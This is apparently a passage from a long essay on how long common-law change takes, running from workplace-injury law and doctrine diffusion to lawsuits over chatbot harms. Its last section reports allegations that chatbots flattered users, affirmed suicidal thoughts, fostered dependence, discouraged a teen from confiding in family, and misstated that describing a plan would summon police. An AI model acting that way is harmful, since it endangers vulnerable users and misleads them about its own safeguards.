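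By then most American courts had already adopted the rule from a Massachusetts case. Nicholas Farwell drove trains for the Boston and Worcester Railroad. In October 1837 a switchman left a switch in the wrong position, the train came off the track, and a wheel crushed Farwell's right hand. Employers are ordinarily liable for harm their employees carelessly cause to others at work. In *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation* (1842), Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw held that this principle protected only strangers. Farwell's rights depended on his contract, and Shaw presumed that his wages included payment for the ordinary risks of the job, including careless colleagues. He also thought workers would be safer if they had to watch one another and quit if the company kept bad staff.

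Farwell's lawyer objected that an engine driver cannot watch a switchman who works in a different department. Shaw replied that no court could say where one department ended and another began. That was a fair point, but it does not show that Farwell could have protected himself. According to the agreed facts, Farwell knew the switchman to be careful, so he had no misconduct to report and no reason to quit.

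*Assumption of risk*, the second defence, grew out of the same decisions. A worker accepted the normal dangers of the job, and any unusual danger that he knew about or that was obvious. A man who noticed a broken machine guard and kept working usually had no claim unless the employer had promised to fix it.

*Contributory negligence* was older, dating from 1809, and applied to other injured people as well as workers. Anyone whose carelessness contributed to the accident recovered nothing. The federal National Commission on State Workmen's Compensation Laws points out in *Historical Development of Workmen's Compensation* (1973) that a worker who was one percent to blame would lose to an employer who was 99 percent to blame.

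The commission cites an estimate that at most 15 percent of injured workers recovered damages, although working conditions or the employer's negligence caused 70 percent of injuries. The gap between these figures overstates the effect of the defences. In the data behind the 70 percent figure, half of all accidents were incidental to the business, and the employer was at fault in fewer than a fifth. Even if courts had abolished all three defences, a large share of injured workers would still have had nobody to sue.

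### Exceptions that never became a rule

American courts narrowed the fellow-servant rule much as New York had narrowed privity. Several accepted the argument about departments that Shaw had rejected. Others treated a manager as a "vice-principal", whose carelessness counted as the employer's own. Employers also had their own duties, such as providing reasonably safe tools and competent coworkers and warning of unusual hazards. In 1860 Wisconsin's supreme court rejected the fellow-servant rule outright, but it soon overruled itself, and no other state high court followed.

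In 1912 an insurance lawyer described the result as a "hodge-podge" that nobody pretended to understand. Yet no court discarded the fellow-servant rule as Cardozo discarded the privity rule in *MacPherson*. Judges had an alternative, since dropping the fellow-servant rule would only have restored the ordinary rule that employers are liable for their employees' negligence on the job.

Witt (1998), in *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910*, thinks the defences lasted because they matched a common belief that skilled workers directed their own labour and were responsible for its dangers. Courts made exceptions where that belief was least plausible, as in large companies with layers of managers. Stein (2008), in *Victorian Tort Liability For Workplace Injuries*, finds a more direct cause in England, where judges interpreted the law to resist employers' liability.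 The National Commission similarly says that many American judges sympathised with management, but adds that legislatures had taken over reform.

Courts also kept the rule because it was long established. In 1912 the United States Supreme Court heard the case of a man named Fetta, who was killed in a railway repair yard when a switching crew carelessly ran a car into it. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes allowed that the fellow-servant doctrine might be "a bad exception to a bad rule". But it was established, he wrote, and courts could not discard it on their "personal notions of what is expedient". Cardozo could present earlier decisions as already moving toward his conclusion, whereas Holmes thought the precedents plainly covered Fetta.

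Judges could have given workers only part of what they eventually got, because a court can abolish a defence but cannot easily set a scale of payments or require every employer to buy insurance.

### Statutes that kept the lawsuit

Legislators first tried to make it easier for injured workers to win lawsuits. Georgia abolished the fellow-servant rule for railways in 1855, and by 1907 twenty-six states had passed some kind of employers' liability act. Many covered only railways, and none removed all three defences for every employer. Congress passed a stronger law for interstate railways in 1908, under which a worker's own carelessness reduced the damages but did not eliminate them.

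In Britain the miners' unions challenged common employment in the courts and failed. Parliament widened the vote in 1867, and the first trade unionists became members of Parliament in 1874. After several bills failed, the Employers' Liability Act 1880 limited the defence, but only in certain situations.

Under all these laws, an injured worker still had to sue and prove that somebody had been careless. The usual witnesses were colleagues, who were reluctant to testify against their employer. Workers who won often waited a long time and gave much of the money to their lawyers.

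### The bargain

Germany had already introduced compulsory accident insurance in 1884, which Chancellor Bismarck promoted partly to weaken the socialists. Britain's Workmen's Compensation Act 1897 made employers in certain dangerous industries pay for accidents at work regardless of fault, unless the worker was guilty of serious and wilful misconduct. The payment was half the worker's previous earnings, up to £1 a week. A worker could still choose to sue for more. In 1906 Parliament extended the scheme to most other occupations.

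New York's 1914 law is an example of the stricter American version. Employers could no longer argue that they had done nothing wrong, and workers could no longer sue for full damages. Instead, an injured worker received medical treatment and a fixed share of lost wages, and the family received payments if the worker died. A commission decided claims, and courts heard appeals only on points of law. Employers had to insure or show that they could pay. A worker could sue an employer that did neither, and that employer could not use any of the three defences.

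The payments were certain but small. Most early American laws set benefits at half of wages, typically capped at $10 to $15 a week, and nearly all imposed a waiting period of a week or two. None expressly covered diseases caused by work. In California in 1956, benefits still replaced only about 12 percent of the median loss to the survivors of a worker killed on the job.

### Why employers and unions came round

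Unions at first opposed compensation. When reformers in New York drafted a bill in 1898, labour leaders feared that state benefits would weaken workers' loyalty to the unions. They also expected juries to award more than any fixed scale if the legislature removed the employers' defences. By 1910 the liability acts had disappointed them, and they were lobbying for compensation. Witt describes skilled workers as hesitant even then, because the new system came with closer control by managers over their work.

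Employers were worried about lawsuits. In New York City, personal injury cases rose from 0.3 percent of all cases in 1870 to 10 percent in 1910. The National Commission also points to Richard Posner's study of published appeal decisions from 1875 to 1905, which found that accident litigation increased greatly and injured people won more often. The study is only indirect evidence of employers' motives, since its sample covered accidents of all kinds and most claims never reach an appeal court.

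Smaller firms also had a competitive reason to support compensation laws. Large companies, especially railways, had set up private relief funds, which earned them a reputation for benevolence. Small manufacturers could not afford such funds and preferred a law that applied to everyone. The National Association of Manufacturers endorsed compensation in 1910.

Historians disagree about whether this was a fair compromise or, as James Weinstein argued, a big-business project presented as reform. Either way, the timing suggests that organised interests mattered more than sympathy. Widows and orphans had been living in poverty for decades by then, and the commission concludes that their poverty had given legislatures little incentive to act.

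Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, puts more weight on machinery, which made injuries more frequent and more severe. He expects a similar scheme for autonomous vehicles. As with products, technology explains why a new rule was needed better than it explains when the rule arrived. English factories were maiming large numbers of workers in the 1840s, half a century before the 1897 Act.

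### Ives and the constitution

Courts struck down the first American workers' compensation laws. Maryland's 1902 law, which covered only deaths, lasted less than three years, and Montana's 1909 law for coal miners also failed. In 1910 New York passed a compulsory act, modelled on the British one, for eight dangerous occupations. A railway worker named Ives claimed compensation under it.

In *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway Co* (1911), New York's highest court held the act unconstitutional because forcing an employer to pay when it had done nothing wrong took its property without due process of law. Judge Werner praised the state commission that had designed the act and accepted that the legislature could abolish the fellow-servant rule and contributory negligence, but he called the act "plainly revolutionary" by common-law standards. He explained that Britain could pass such a law because it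 had no written constitution to limit Parliament.

In effect, the court turned the common law's requirement of fault into a constitutional limit on legislators. Theodore Roosevelt was so angry that he called for laws allowing the public to recall judicial decisions. The idea frightened some conservatives into supporting more conventional ways to establish compensation. Washington's supreme court upheld its own state's compulsory law six months after *Ives*.

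New York amended its constitution, effective January 1914, to permit compensation without fault. The legislature passed a new law, and payments began that July, four years after the first act. In September a night watchman named Jacob White died in an accident while guarding tools and materials for a new railway station. His widow won an award, and the railway took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court.

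The court upheld the law in *New York Central v White* (1917). It reasoned that nobody has a right to insist that a rule of law stay unchanged for their benefit, and that a state may replace the old rules on workplace injury if the substitute is reasonably just.

*Ives* did more lasting damage outside New York, where many legislatures feared the same result and made their schemes optional or limited them to hazardous work. Most states had already chosen these weaker designs by 1917, when the Supreme Court removed the constitutional doubt.

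### From 1911 to 1948

Wisconsin's 1911 act was the first general state compensation law to take effect and survive, and Nevada, New Jersey, California and Washington followed that year. Witt counts thirty-nine states with such laws by the end of the decade. The National Commission counts only twenty-four jurisdictions by 1925, a figure that is hard to reconcile with Witt's and probably too low.

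The speed of this wave can make legislatures seem quicker to act than they were. They could have abolished the fellow-servant rule at any time after 1842, and Georgia showed how in 1855, but fifty-six years then passed before a general compensation law took lasting effect in any state. *Ives* accounts for four years of New York's delay. Mississippi, which kept privity until 1966, did not pass its compensation law until 1948.

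In the same year, Britain abolished the defence of common employment. The 1897 Act had left the right to sue in place, so workers who sought full damages still faced that defence for another half-century.

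## How long common-law change takes

The changes in the last four sections took from a few years to more than a century, depending on the interval used. The table gives all three intervals for each change and shows the subtraction. Manufacturers' liability has two rows because courts dropped the privity requirement and the need to prove carelessness at different times.

| Change | Lifetime of the old rule | Challenge period | Diffusion |
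|---|---|---|---|
| Privity | 1916 − 1842 = 74 years | 1916 − 1882 = 34 years | 1946 − 1916 = 30 years (Massachusetts); 1966 − 1916 = 50 years (Mississippi) |
| Proof of carelessness in product cases | 1963 − 1916 = 47 years | 1963 − 1944 = 19 years | 1974 − 1963 = 11 years (41 states) |
| Privacy | No old rule | 1905 − 1890 = 15 years | 1964 − 1905 = 59 years (35 states); 1998 − 1905 = 93 years (Minnesota) |
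| Native title in Australia | 1992 − 1847 = 145 years | 1992 − 1971 = 21 years | None, because one court decides for the whole country |
| Workplace injury (by statute) | 1911 − 1842 = 69 years | 1911 − 1855 = 56 years | 1920 − 1911 = 9 years (39 states); 1948 − 1911 = 37 years (Mississippi) |

Some of these dates are debatable. The challenge to privity starts in 1882 because the scaffold case was the first in which New York's highest court let a stranger to the contract sue over something that was dangerous only because it was badly made. The native title row starts with the colonial ruling of 1847, and starting instead with the Privy Council's 1889 remark would shorten the doctrine's lifetime to 103 years. For workplace injury, the dates are those of Georgia's railway statute (1855) and the first general compensation law that lasted (1911).

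The challenge periods for the four judge-made changes lasted 34, 19, 15 and 21 years. The average is about 22 years, but it does not describe the wait in any one jurisdiction. Australia's entire delay was only slightly longer than 22 years, while Mississippi courts kept privity for fifty years after New York had dropped it. The average also includes privacy, where Georgia's judges had no precedent to overrule.

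The average lifetime of a rule is a poor guide to how long change takes. The three judge-made rules with a measurable lifetime lasted 89 years on average, mostly because one lasted 145 years in Australia, where almost nobody sued during that time. The time a doctrine takes to spread between states also depends heavily on whether one looks at the last state or a typical one. Fourteen of the 48 states protected privacy in some form by 1940, and 35 of 50 did by 1964. The middle state therefore began protecting it between 35 and 59 years after Georgia, long before Minnesota did.

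### Hospitals, churches and the YMCA

Charitable immunity is a useful check on these figures because the rule spread across the country and then collapsed within a century. It barred patients from suing non-profit hospitals for the carelessness of their staff, and it also protected churches, colleges and the YMCA. *The Impact of Changes in Judicial Doctrine* (Canon and Jaros, 1979) traced the rule's status in every state.

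The House of Lords adopted the rule of charitable immunity in 1846, and Massachusetts followed in 1876, after English courts had begun rejecting it. By 1938, 40 state high courts had accepted it. In 1942 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to apply it, in an opinion by Judge Wiley Rutledge that prompted other courts to reconsider. By 1975, 35 states had abolished or rejected the immunity, five kept part of it, seven kept all of it and three had never ruled.

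The immunity lasted 66 years in America, from 1876 until the leading decision in 1942, and its replacement took another 33 years to reach 35 states. Both figures are close to those for privity. The immunity had taken 62 years to reach 40 states, so judges dropped it considerably faster than they had adopted it.

### What the diffusion studies measured

The political scientists Canon and Baum (1981), in *Patterns of Adoption of Tort Law Innovations*, followed 23 new tort doctrines through the state courts between 1876 and 1975. They concluded that judge-made doctrines spread by a very different process from legislation, and that a major reason appears to be that courts depend on litigants to bring cases that let them change the law. A judge who likes another state's doctrine may wait decades for the right case, as Mississippi's judges did with privity, while a legislator who likes another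 state's statute can introduce a copy right away.

If that is right, when a state adopts a doctrine depends partly on luck, and the order of adoption should be somewhat irregular. Consistent with this, *Ecology and Culture in the Communication of Precedent among State Supreme Courts* reports that Canon and Baum found little sign that doctrines spread region by region.

Lutz, in *Publius*, studied eight tort doctrines and found that some states led their regions in judge-made law, including some that had not been especially early adopters. But most of these states were not leaders in legislation. This supports Canon and Baum's main point and means that a state's record of pioneering legislation is a poor guide to what its courts will do.

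Robert Bird and Donald Smythe have the most detailed study of timing. In *The Structure of American Legal Institutions and the Diffusion of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (2008), they examined the rule that an American employer may dismiss a worker at any time for any reason. Courts had settled on that rule by the early twentieth century, and by the middle of the century few people even challenged it. A California court made the first exception in 1959, and three exceptions eventually developed:

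- *Public policy*: an employer may not dismiss someone for, say, serving on a jury or refusing to commit perjury. Forty-three states adopted this.
- *Implied contract*: an employer must keep promises about dismissal that it made in a staff handbook. Forty-one states adopted this.
- *Good faith*: an employer may not dismiss someone in order to avoid paying what it owes, such as a pension about to vest. Only eleven states adopted this.

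The public policy exception hardly spread for twenty years after 1959, but 34 states adopted it between 1979 and 1994. The implied contract exception spread faster. Michigan's highest court adopted it in a widely publicised 1980 case, and 27 states had it by 1986.

Bird and Smythe studied which earlier decisions had persuaded judges. Using all fifty states over 22 years (1,100 combinations of state and year), they estimated the *hazard*, the chance that a state which had not yet adopted an exception would do so in a given year. Their type of model can be written as *h* = 1 − exp(−exp(*a* + *bx*)), where *a* is a separate constant for each year, *x* is a possible influence, and a positive *b* means that more of *x* makes adoption more likely. States leave the sample once they adopt the exception, and those that never adopt it stay in until the end, so the estimates reflect them too.

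The most important influence was the share of states in the same federal circuit (the region covered by one federal appeals court) that had already adopted the exception. For the public policy and implied contract exceptions, this share predicted adoption better than neighbouring states' decisions did. The result is odd because federal circuits have no authority over these questions of state law. Bird and Smythe suggest that judges in a circuit meet at the same conferences and write to one another. They cite an earlier researcher who read the papers of a federal judge in Iowa and found letters to judges in Arkansas and North Dakota, which are in the same circuit, but none to judges in neighbouring Illinois or Wisconsin.

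Unemployment, union membership and the size of the workforce had no measurable effect. Judges also said little about economics. In another survey that Bird and Smythe cite, courts that refused to adopt an exception gave 61 reasons, only one of them economic. But Bird and Smythe acknowledge that their method cannot show whether a decision elsewhere in the circuit persuaded the judges or simply encouraged a dismissed worker's lawyer to take the case. This difference matters for predicting the next change.

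*Social Network Analysis and the Diffusion of the Strict Liability Rule* (2012) later applied a similar method to strict liability for manufacturing defects from 1963 to 1987. Federal circuits again mattered more than economic or political conditions. Courts were also more willing to adopt strict liability when either party controlled both the governor's office and the legislature. This may seem surprising, since a united government can more easily pass a statute overriding the courts.

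### A rule that would not settle

All these studies count adoptions, which doesn't show whether a doctrine stays settled once most states have it. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer tested this in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (2010) using the economic loss rule, under which a person who has lost only money, without any injury or damage to other property, cannot sue in tort. If a builder installs windows badly and they let in rain, the owner can sue in tort for the ruined furniture but must rely on the contract to recover for the windows.

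"The Evolution of a Legal Rule" examines 461 state appeal decisions on construction disputes from 1970 to 2005 that involved the economic loss rule, which generally bars tort claims for purely financial losses. Courts applied the rule in about 63 percent of cases and used a widely accepted exception, such as fraud, in about 25 percent. In the other 12 percent, they used an exception that courts elsewhere had rejected. Colorado consistently let homeowners sue careless builders in tort, while neighbouring Utah did not.

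For the first twenty years or so, the exceptions became rarer and the law seemed to be settling. From the mid-1990s they became more common again, including the ones most courts rejected. According to the paper, a study written ten years earlier would have found a rule converging on near-universal acceptance. Nothing obvious had changed in the building trade during that time. The paper also found that judges' politics, the way states choose judges and regional economic growth did not explain the differences between states.

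Their search picked up only cases whose summaries used the phrase "economic loss", so it missed many from the 1970s and 1980s. They think this hid some early victories for plaintiffs, in which case the early decline in exceptions was probably steeper than it looks. The missing cases would not explain the later rise. A diffusion figure like the 11 years for strict liability therefore shows when most states had adopted the rule, but is little evidence of whether they continued to agree on what it meant. The disputes over defective designs showed that they did not.

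### Do statutes spread faster?

Some statutes spread quickly between states. All 48 states had old age assistance programmes within three years of the Social Security Act of 1935, and 39 states passed workers' compensation laws in about nine years, if Witt's count is right. But two states introduced early voting in 1970 and no others followed until the 1990s, and only eleven states passed bottle deposit laws between 1971 and 2002. Virginia Gray's *Innovation in the States* (1973), a study of how laws spread between legislatures, also shows that many statutes took a long time to reach every state.

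Strict liability reached 41 states in about a decade, roughly as fast as workers' compensation. So the gap between fast and slow statutes is larger than any general gap between statutes and judge-made rules. Legislation has covered the country in three years, which no judge-made doctrine in these studies did, but that legislation followed an act of Congress. State legislatures acting on their own have often been as slow as courts. State laws first adopted after about 1965 have generally spread faster than earlier ones, so figures from before the First World War may overstate how long a popular statute would take to spread today.

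### What sets the pace

Judges can change a doctrine only by deciding a lawsuit that raises it, and Bird and Smythe describe three things that must happen first. An injured person must think of suing, a lawyer must agree to take the case, and the court must reach the disputed question. A decision in another state can make each of these more likely.

More lawsuits do not always mean faster change. The size of a state's workforce, a rough proxy for the number of disputed dismissals, did not predict when its courts would act. In the construction disputes that Niblett and colleagues studied, experience seems to have made courts more consistent. States with more disputes used the unusual exceptions less often, and in states with more than ten cases, judges were more likely to use them in the first ten than in later ones. The number of cases probably matters most when there are hardly any, as in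 Mississippi between 1928 and 1954.

Money affects which cases are appealed. The Yolngu clans did not appeal in 1971, so a single trial judge's view of native title stood for 21 years. The Meriam litigation that overturned it took ten years and needed two High Court rulings. American plaintiffs' lawyers dealt with the expense by pooling expert witnesses and tactics after the Second World War, but few other groups of claimants have had similar support.

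Defendants can also keep a question open by settling, as the defendants did after the Australian privacy awards of 2003 and 2007. No higher court had decided the question when Parliament legislated in 2024. Settlement probably delays reversals of precedent more than extensions, because a defendant with a favourable precedent has a reason to settle to protect it.

A short, quotable rule speeds adoption. Courts adopted both strict liability and the privacy torts in Prosser's wording. He also made it easier for judges to adopt intentional infliction of emotional distress by grouping it with assault and battery in his treatise, which let them write as though the new tort were an old one. Good drafting is not enough, however, since *MacPherson* spread slowly after the first Restatement.

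Pressure from outside the common law can be decisive when it binds the court. English judges refused to protect privacy in *Kaye* but protected it after the Human Rights Act, and *Mabo* would have lost in 1988 without the Racial Discrimination Act. Pressure that is only persuasive has weaker effects. In 1986 the U.S. Supreme Court endorsed the economic loss rule in a shipping case that did not bind state courts. State decisions that cited the case denied the claim 76 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for decisions after 1986 that did not cite it. But Niblett and colleagues found that the case had no effect on the speed of convergence, and they suspect that some judges cited it to justify a result they had already chosen.

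Judges are slower to overturn a rule that people have relied on, and a legislature may restore it if they do. Courts that abolished charitable immunity often pointed out that hospitals could now buy liability insurance, which had hardly existed in the nineteenth century. Michigan's court applied its new rule only to future accidents so that it would not ruin hospitals without insurance. Hospital administrators lobbied hard against abolition, and in 1959 the legislatures of Kansas and New Jersey restored the immunity, although New Jersey let patients recover up to $10,000. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down that state's statute in 1964.

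The administrators had grounds for their claims about cost. Canon and Jaros compared hospital room rates two, four and six years after each change and found that they almost always rose more in states that had abolished the immunity than in states that had kept it. A simpler year-by-year comparison of the two groups was inconclusive, and their only economic control for each state was income per head. Their result is still a reasonable indication that insurance costs reached patients' bills, and it explains why judges who overturn a widely used rule can expect opposition.

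Early cases can distort a rule for a long time. Kyle Graham, who has studied how tort law first dealt with cars, aeroplanes, broadcasting and Tasers, argues that the first suits over a new technology may be unlike later ones, yet the rules they produce last surprisingly long. Judges also draw analogies from how a thing looks, and these tend to work less well over time. The dispute over whether a car resembled a carriage is a good example, though *Winterbottom* may be a better one because it did not involve a manufacturer.

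Graham adds that early adopters of a technology may find it harder to recover damages than people injured after it has gone mainstream, and that doubt about whether anyone can win may keep suits away for years. Lawyers' reluctance therefore causes part of the delay, since they are waiting for a favourable decision that courts cannot issue until someone sues.

### What the sample leaves out

The cases in the earlier sections were chosen because courts abandoned the old rule. This selection makes courts look faster than they are, because the average leaves out rules that courts never abandoned, which have no end date.

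Averaging only the rules that courts overturned can understate how long change takes. Suppose people seriously challenge ten old rules. Courts overturn four, after 15, 19, 21 and 34 years, and the other six are still in force after 50. The four took about 22 years on average, but the median wait for all ten is more than 50 years. Nobody knows what proportion of seriously challenged rules survive, because historians write about *MacPherson* and seldom about failed suits.

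Many doctrines have survived in the courts. No American high court permanently abandoned the fellow-servant rule before legislatures replaced it. Employers may still dismiss most workers without giving a reason. Three exceptions have narrowed that rule, but Florida, Georgia and Rhode Island never adopted any of them, and only eleven states adopted the good faith exception. Canon and Baum's study has a milder version of the same problem, because a doctrine had to be adopted somewhere before anyone would think of tracking it. Bird and Smythe's method accounts for states that refuse to adopt a rule, but not for rules that no state ever adopted.

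The length of the change also depends on the starting date. On a strict reading, the first judge to attack privity outright was Coxe, dissenting in the Cadillac case of 1915, so the challenge took one year, ending in 1916. A historian could as reasonably start with the mislabelled-poison case of 1852, which makes it 64 years.

Changing this one date raises the average for the four judge-made changes from 14 years, (1 + 19 + 15 + 21) ÷ 4, to about 30, (64 + 19 + 15 + 21) ÷ 4. The table uses 1882, which lies between the two dates and could easily be off by a decade.

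### Two ranges

Extending an existing doctrine plausibly takes three to fifteen years from the first serious suit to a binding decision that other courts begin to follow. The low end is roughly the length of one case with its appeals. In *Lake v. Wal-Mart*, the ruling came three years after the plaintiffs took their holiday film to be developed. The high end allows time for a few courts to disagree first. Courts took from a few years to fifteen years to extend section 402A to faulty designs and inadequate warnings.

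An extension can take much longer if a state's highest court refuses it early on. New York's judges rejected claims over a saw wheel and a boiler in the 1870s, and thirty years passed before they extended their exception for poison to cover a scaffold.

For a reversal, the comparable range is 15 to 35 years from the first serious challenge to the leading decision. Where each state decides for itself, it may have taken 30 to 75 years from that challenge for most states to follow. This took 30 years for strict liability (1944 to 1974), 64 for privity (1882 to 1946) and 74 for privacy (1890 to 1964), though privacy was a long extension rather than a true reversal. A country with a single highest court for such questions, like Australia, avoids the wait for other states to follow.

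Both ranges apply only if the change happens at all, a condition that matters much more for reversal. They also apply only if no legislature steps in, as New York's did a year after *Roberson*.

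## Chatbot injury suits: testing product liability on AI

Since October 2024, families and users have been suing AI companies over suicides, delusions and killings that they blame on chatbots. Many of their claims would extend existing rules on duty, design and warnings. The rest would require courts to abandon a rule, which takes much longer when it happens at all. No appeal court has yet decided whether a chatbot is a product, so these suits are only an early test of how long either kind of change takes.

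### A book about mushrooms

Strict liability applies to products but not to services, so someone hurt by a surgeon or an accountant ordinarily has to prove carelessness. For decades courts treated software like a service. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* that judges handled complaints about programs and computer games mostly as contract disputes, under the terms customers accept before they start.

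A second rule kept ideas out of product liability. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, arguing that the book was a defective product. A federal appeals court in California held that the paper and binding were a product but the information was not. The judges worried that strict liability would make authors afraid to publish. They also remarked that software might be a product if it failed to do what its makers designed it to do, but this did not affect the decision.

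The American Law Institute's third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, but includes other things, such as electricity, when people buy and use them in much the same way. Plaintiffs who sue over apps have used this broader category to argue that apps are products.

### Design and content in the social media cases

California rulings in 2023 show how unsettled the question had become. In March a state judge dismissed a design claim against Facebook because a platform that connects its users was "more akin to a service than a product". The judge did not consider whether a single feature, such as Facebook's recommendation algorithm, might be a product. In October the state judge in charge of a large group of social media cases also ruled that platforms were not products, but let the plaintiffs sue for negligence.

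In the third ruling, a federal judge considered the challenged features one at a time instead of classifying a whole platform. Plaintiffs could bring a product claim over a feature that resembled tangible property, but not if they were really objecting to ideas or expression. This approach allows a claim about a missing age check but not one about what somebody posted. It also helped plaintiffs get around Section 230, the federal statute that protects online services from liability for what their users publish.

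The first big verdict was for negligence rather than product liability. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing and running their platforms, and that this was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she became addicted as a child. The award was $6 million, and in June a judge refused to overturn it, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. The state judge had already rejected the product claims, so the jury never had to decide whether Instagram was a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues for treating platforms as products, and compares this with the way California modernised consumer protection a century ago.

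The verdict matters to chatbot companies mainly because it shows that a plaintiff can win without establishing that the software is a product. Whether software counts as a product decides whether the plaintiff has to prove carelessness, but this matters less in cases about defective design, where courts often ask much the same question either way.

Courts have also limited who can sue. In November 2026, a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok over children's mental health (Law360, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

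### Garcia v Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where users talk to AI "characters", many made by other users and modelled on parents, girlfriends or people from television. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued its maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide less than a year after he started using the app, and she said he had become addicted to it. Her lawyers later described the case as the first wrongful death suit against an AI company on such grounds.

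The company asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing among other things that its chatbot was a service and that its output was protected speech. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. On 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead.

Conway followed the social media approach on the product question. Garcia objected both to what the characters had said, including sexual remarks and remarks about suicide, and to how the company had built the app. *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) lists the alleged design defects: the characters had human mannerisms, and the app did not check users' ages, let them exclude indecent content, or give them a way to report a problem. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims concerned such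 defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the conversations may have done the harm, but were possible only because of the alleged defects. She could cite a Florida trial court that had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in 2022 on similar grounds.

Garcia had less trouble alleging a duty of care. Under a 1992 decision of Florida's highest court, someone who foreseeably creates a risk they can control must lessen it or protect others from it. It was enough for Garcia to allege that the defendants knew the dangers and released the app anyway.

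Google argued that the complaint did not identify any Google part inside the app. Conway pointed to Garcia's allegation that Character Technologies built the app on Google's architecture, using Google's technology and infrastructure. That could make Google liable as the maker of a component part, a kind of liability that Cardozo left open in *MacPherson*.

The free-speech defence has failed for now. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, because the defendants had not explained why "words strung together" by a language model should count. An appeal court could easily disagree. The U.S. Supreme Court used the First Amendment to cut back the privacy torts decades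 after state judges had created them, and it could limit chatbot liability in the same way.

I'd be careful about reading the ruling as a change in the law.

The decision binds no other court, and Conway based it on untested allegations. The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* goes further than the decision, though the article itself describes only a possible shift.

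The distinction between design and content is also harder to apply to a chatbot than to Instagram, where users write the posts and the company builds the scrolling. A chatbot's mannerisms exist only in its words, which come from the system the company designed. A plaintiff can describe nearly any harmful reply as a design defect if a human-sounding tone counts as design, but can challenge little beyond age checks and reporting buttons if it counts as expression. Conway did not have to decide whether tone is design or expression.

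No higher court settled the question either. In July 2025 Conway refused to allow an early appeal, so the defendants would have had to wait for a final judgment to appeal. By June 2026 Character.AI had settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). The settlement avoided the risk of an appeal ruling that would help other plaintiffs, including five more families whom Garcia's lawyers had taken on by late 2025.

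### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to their law firm (Edelson, 2026), they allege that GPT-4o, the model he was using, made him psychologically dependent, affirmed his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

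Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. Four concerned people who had died by suicide, and three were brought by people who had survived what their lawyers call delusional disorders. The central accusation is that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning too ready to flatter and agree (Fortune, 2025).

The lawyers asked for one court to handle all eight cases. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and First County Bank, which was suing over a killing, opposed it. The Raines had the oldest case and probably the most to lose from waiting for the others. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted the request for twelve suits, under the number JCCP 5431, and paused them all until a coordination judge took over (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026).

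At a hearing in July, plaintiffs' lawyers told that judge, Ethan Schulman, that the roughly two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more. Swift (2026) expected the litigation to last for years, in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. In August, Schulman appointed four co-lead lawyers and a steering committee for the plaintiffs and warned them to work "without undue disagreement or delay", according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December there were 33 suits.

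The plaintiffs object to ChatGPT's features rather than to particular replies. These features include a memory that stores intimate details, human mannerisms, a tendency to mirror and affirm the user's emotions, constant prompts to continue the conversation, and availability at any hour. The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI tested the model too little and gave no proper warning. Karen Enneking's case concerns a more specific failure. Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* alleges that ChatGPT had told her son Joshua that describing an imminent plan would bring in the police. It alleges that he spent hours describing one on the day he died, and that nobody came because there was no system of human review.

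In its filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service". The label has some basis, since OpenAI runs the model on its own computers, people use it under written terms, and its answers vary from user to user. But millions of people use the same model and none of them can inspect it, and Traynor's 1944 reasons for strict liability apply to OpenAI about as well as they did to a Coca-Cola bottler.

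McWaters and Stubblefield take the official title, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", as a sign that the courts are receptive to the product argument. But the title doesn't settle that argument, and no ruling on it by Schulman had been reported by early December 2026. None of the cases had reached a jury by then.

OpenAI may win some of these suits whether or not ChatGPT counts as a product. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint, it said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. This argument concerns causation, which the plaintiffs must prove under either theory. If a jury accepted it, the Raines would lose and the verdict would set no precedent.

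The plaintiffs may also have to show that a safer design was feasible. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses certain words over others. If he is right, plaintiffs cannot point to a faulty line of code. This seems a better defense against complaints about a single reply than against complaints about memory or age checks, which engineers add on purpose. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the Raines also allege OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

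### When the user harms somebody else

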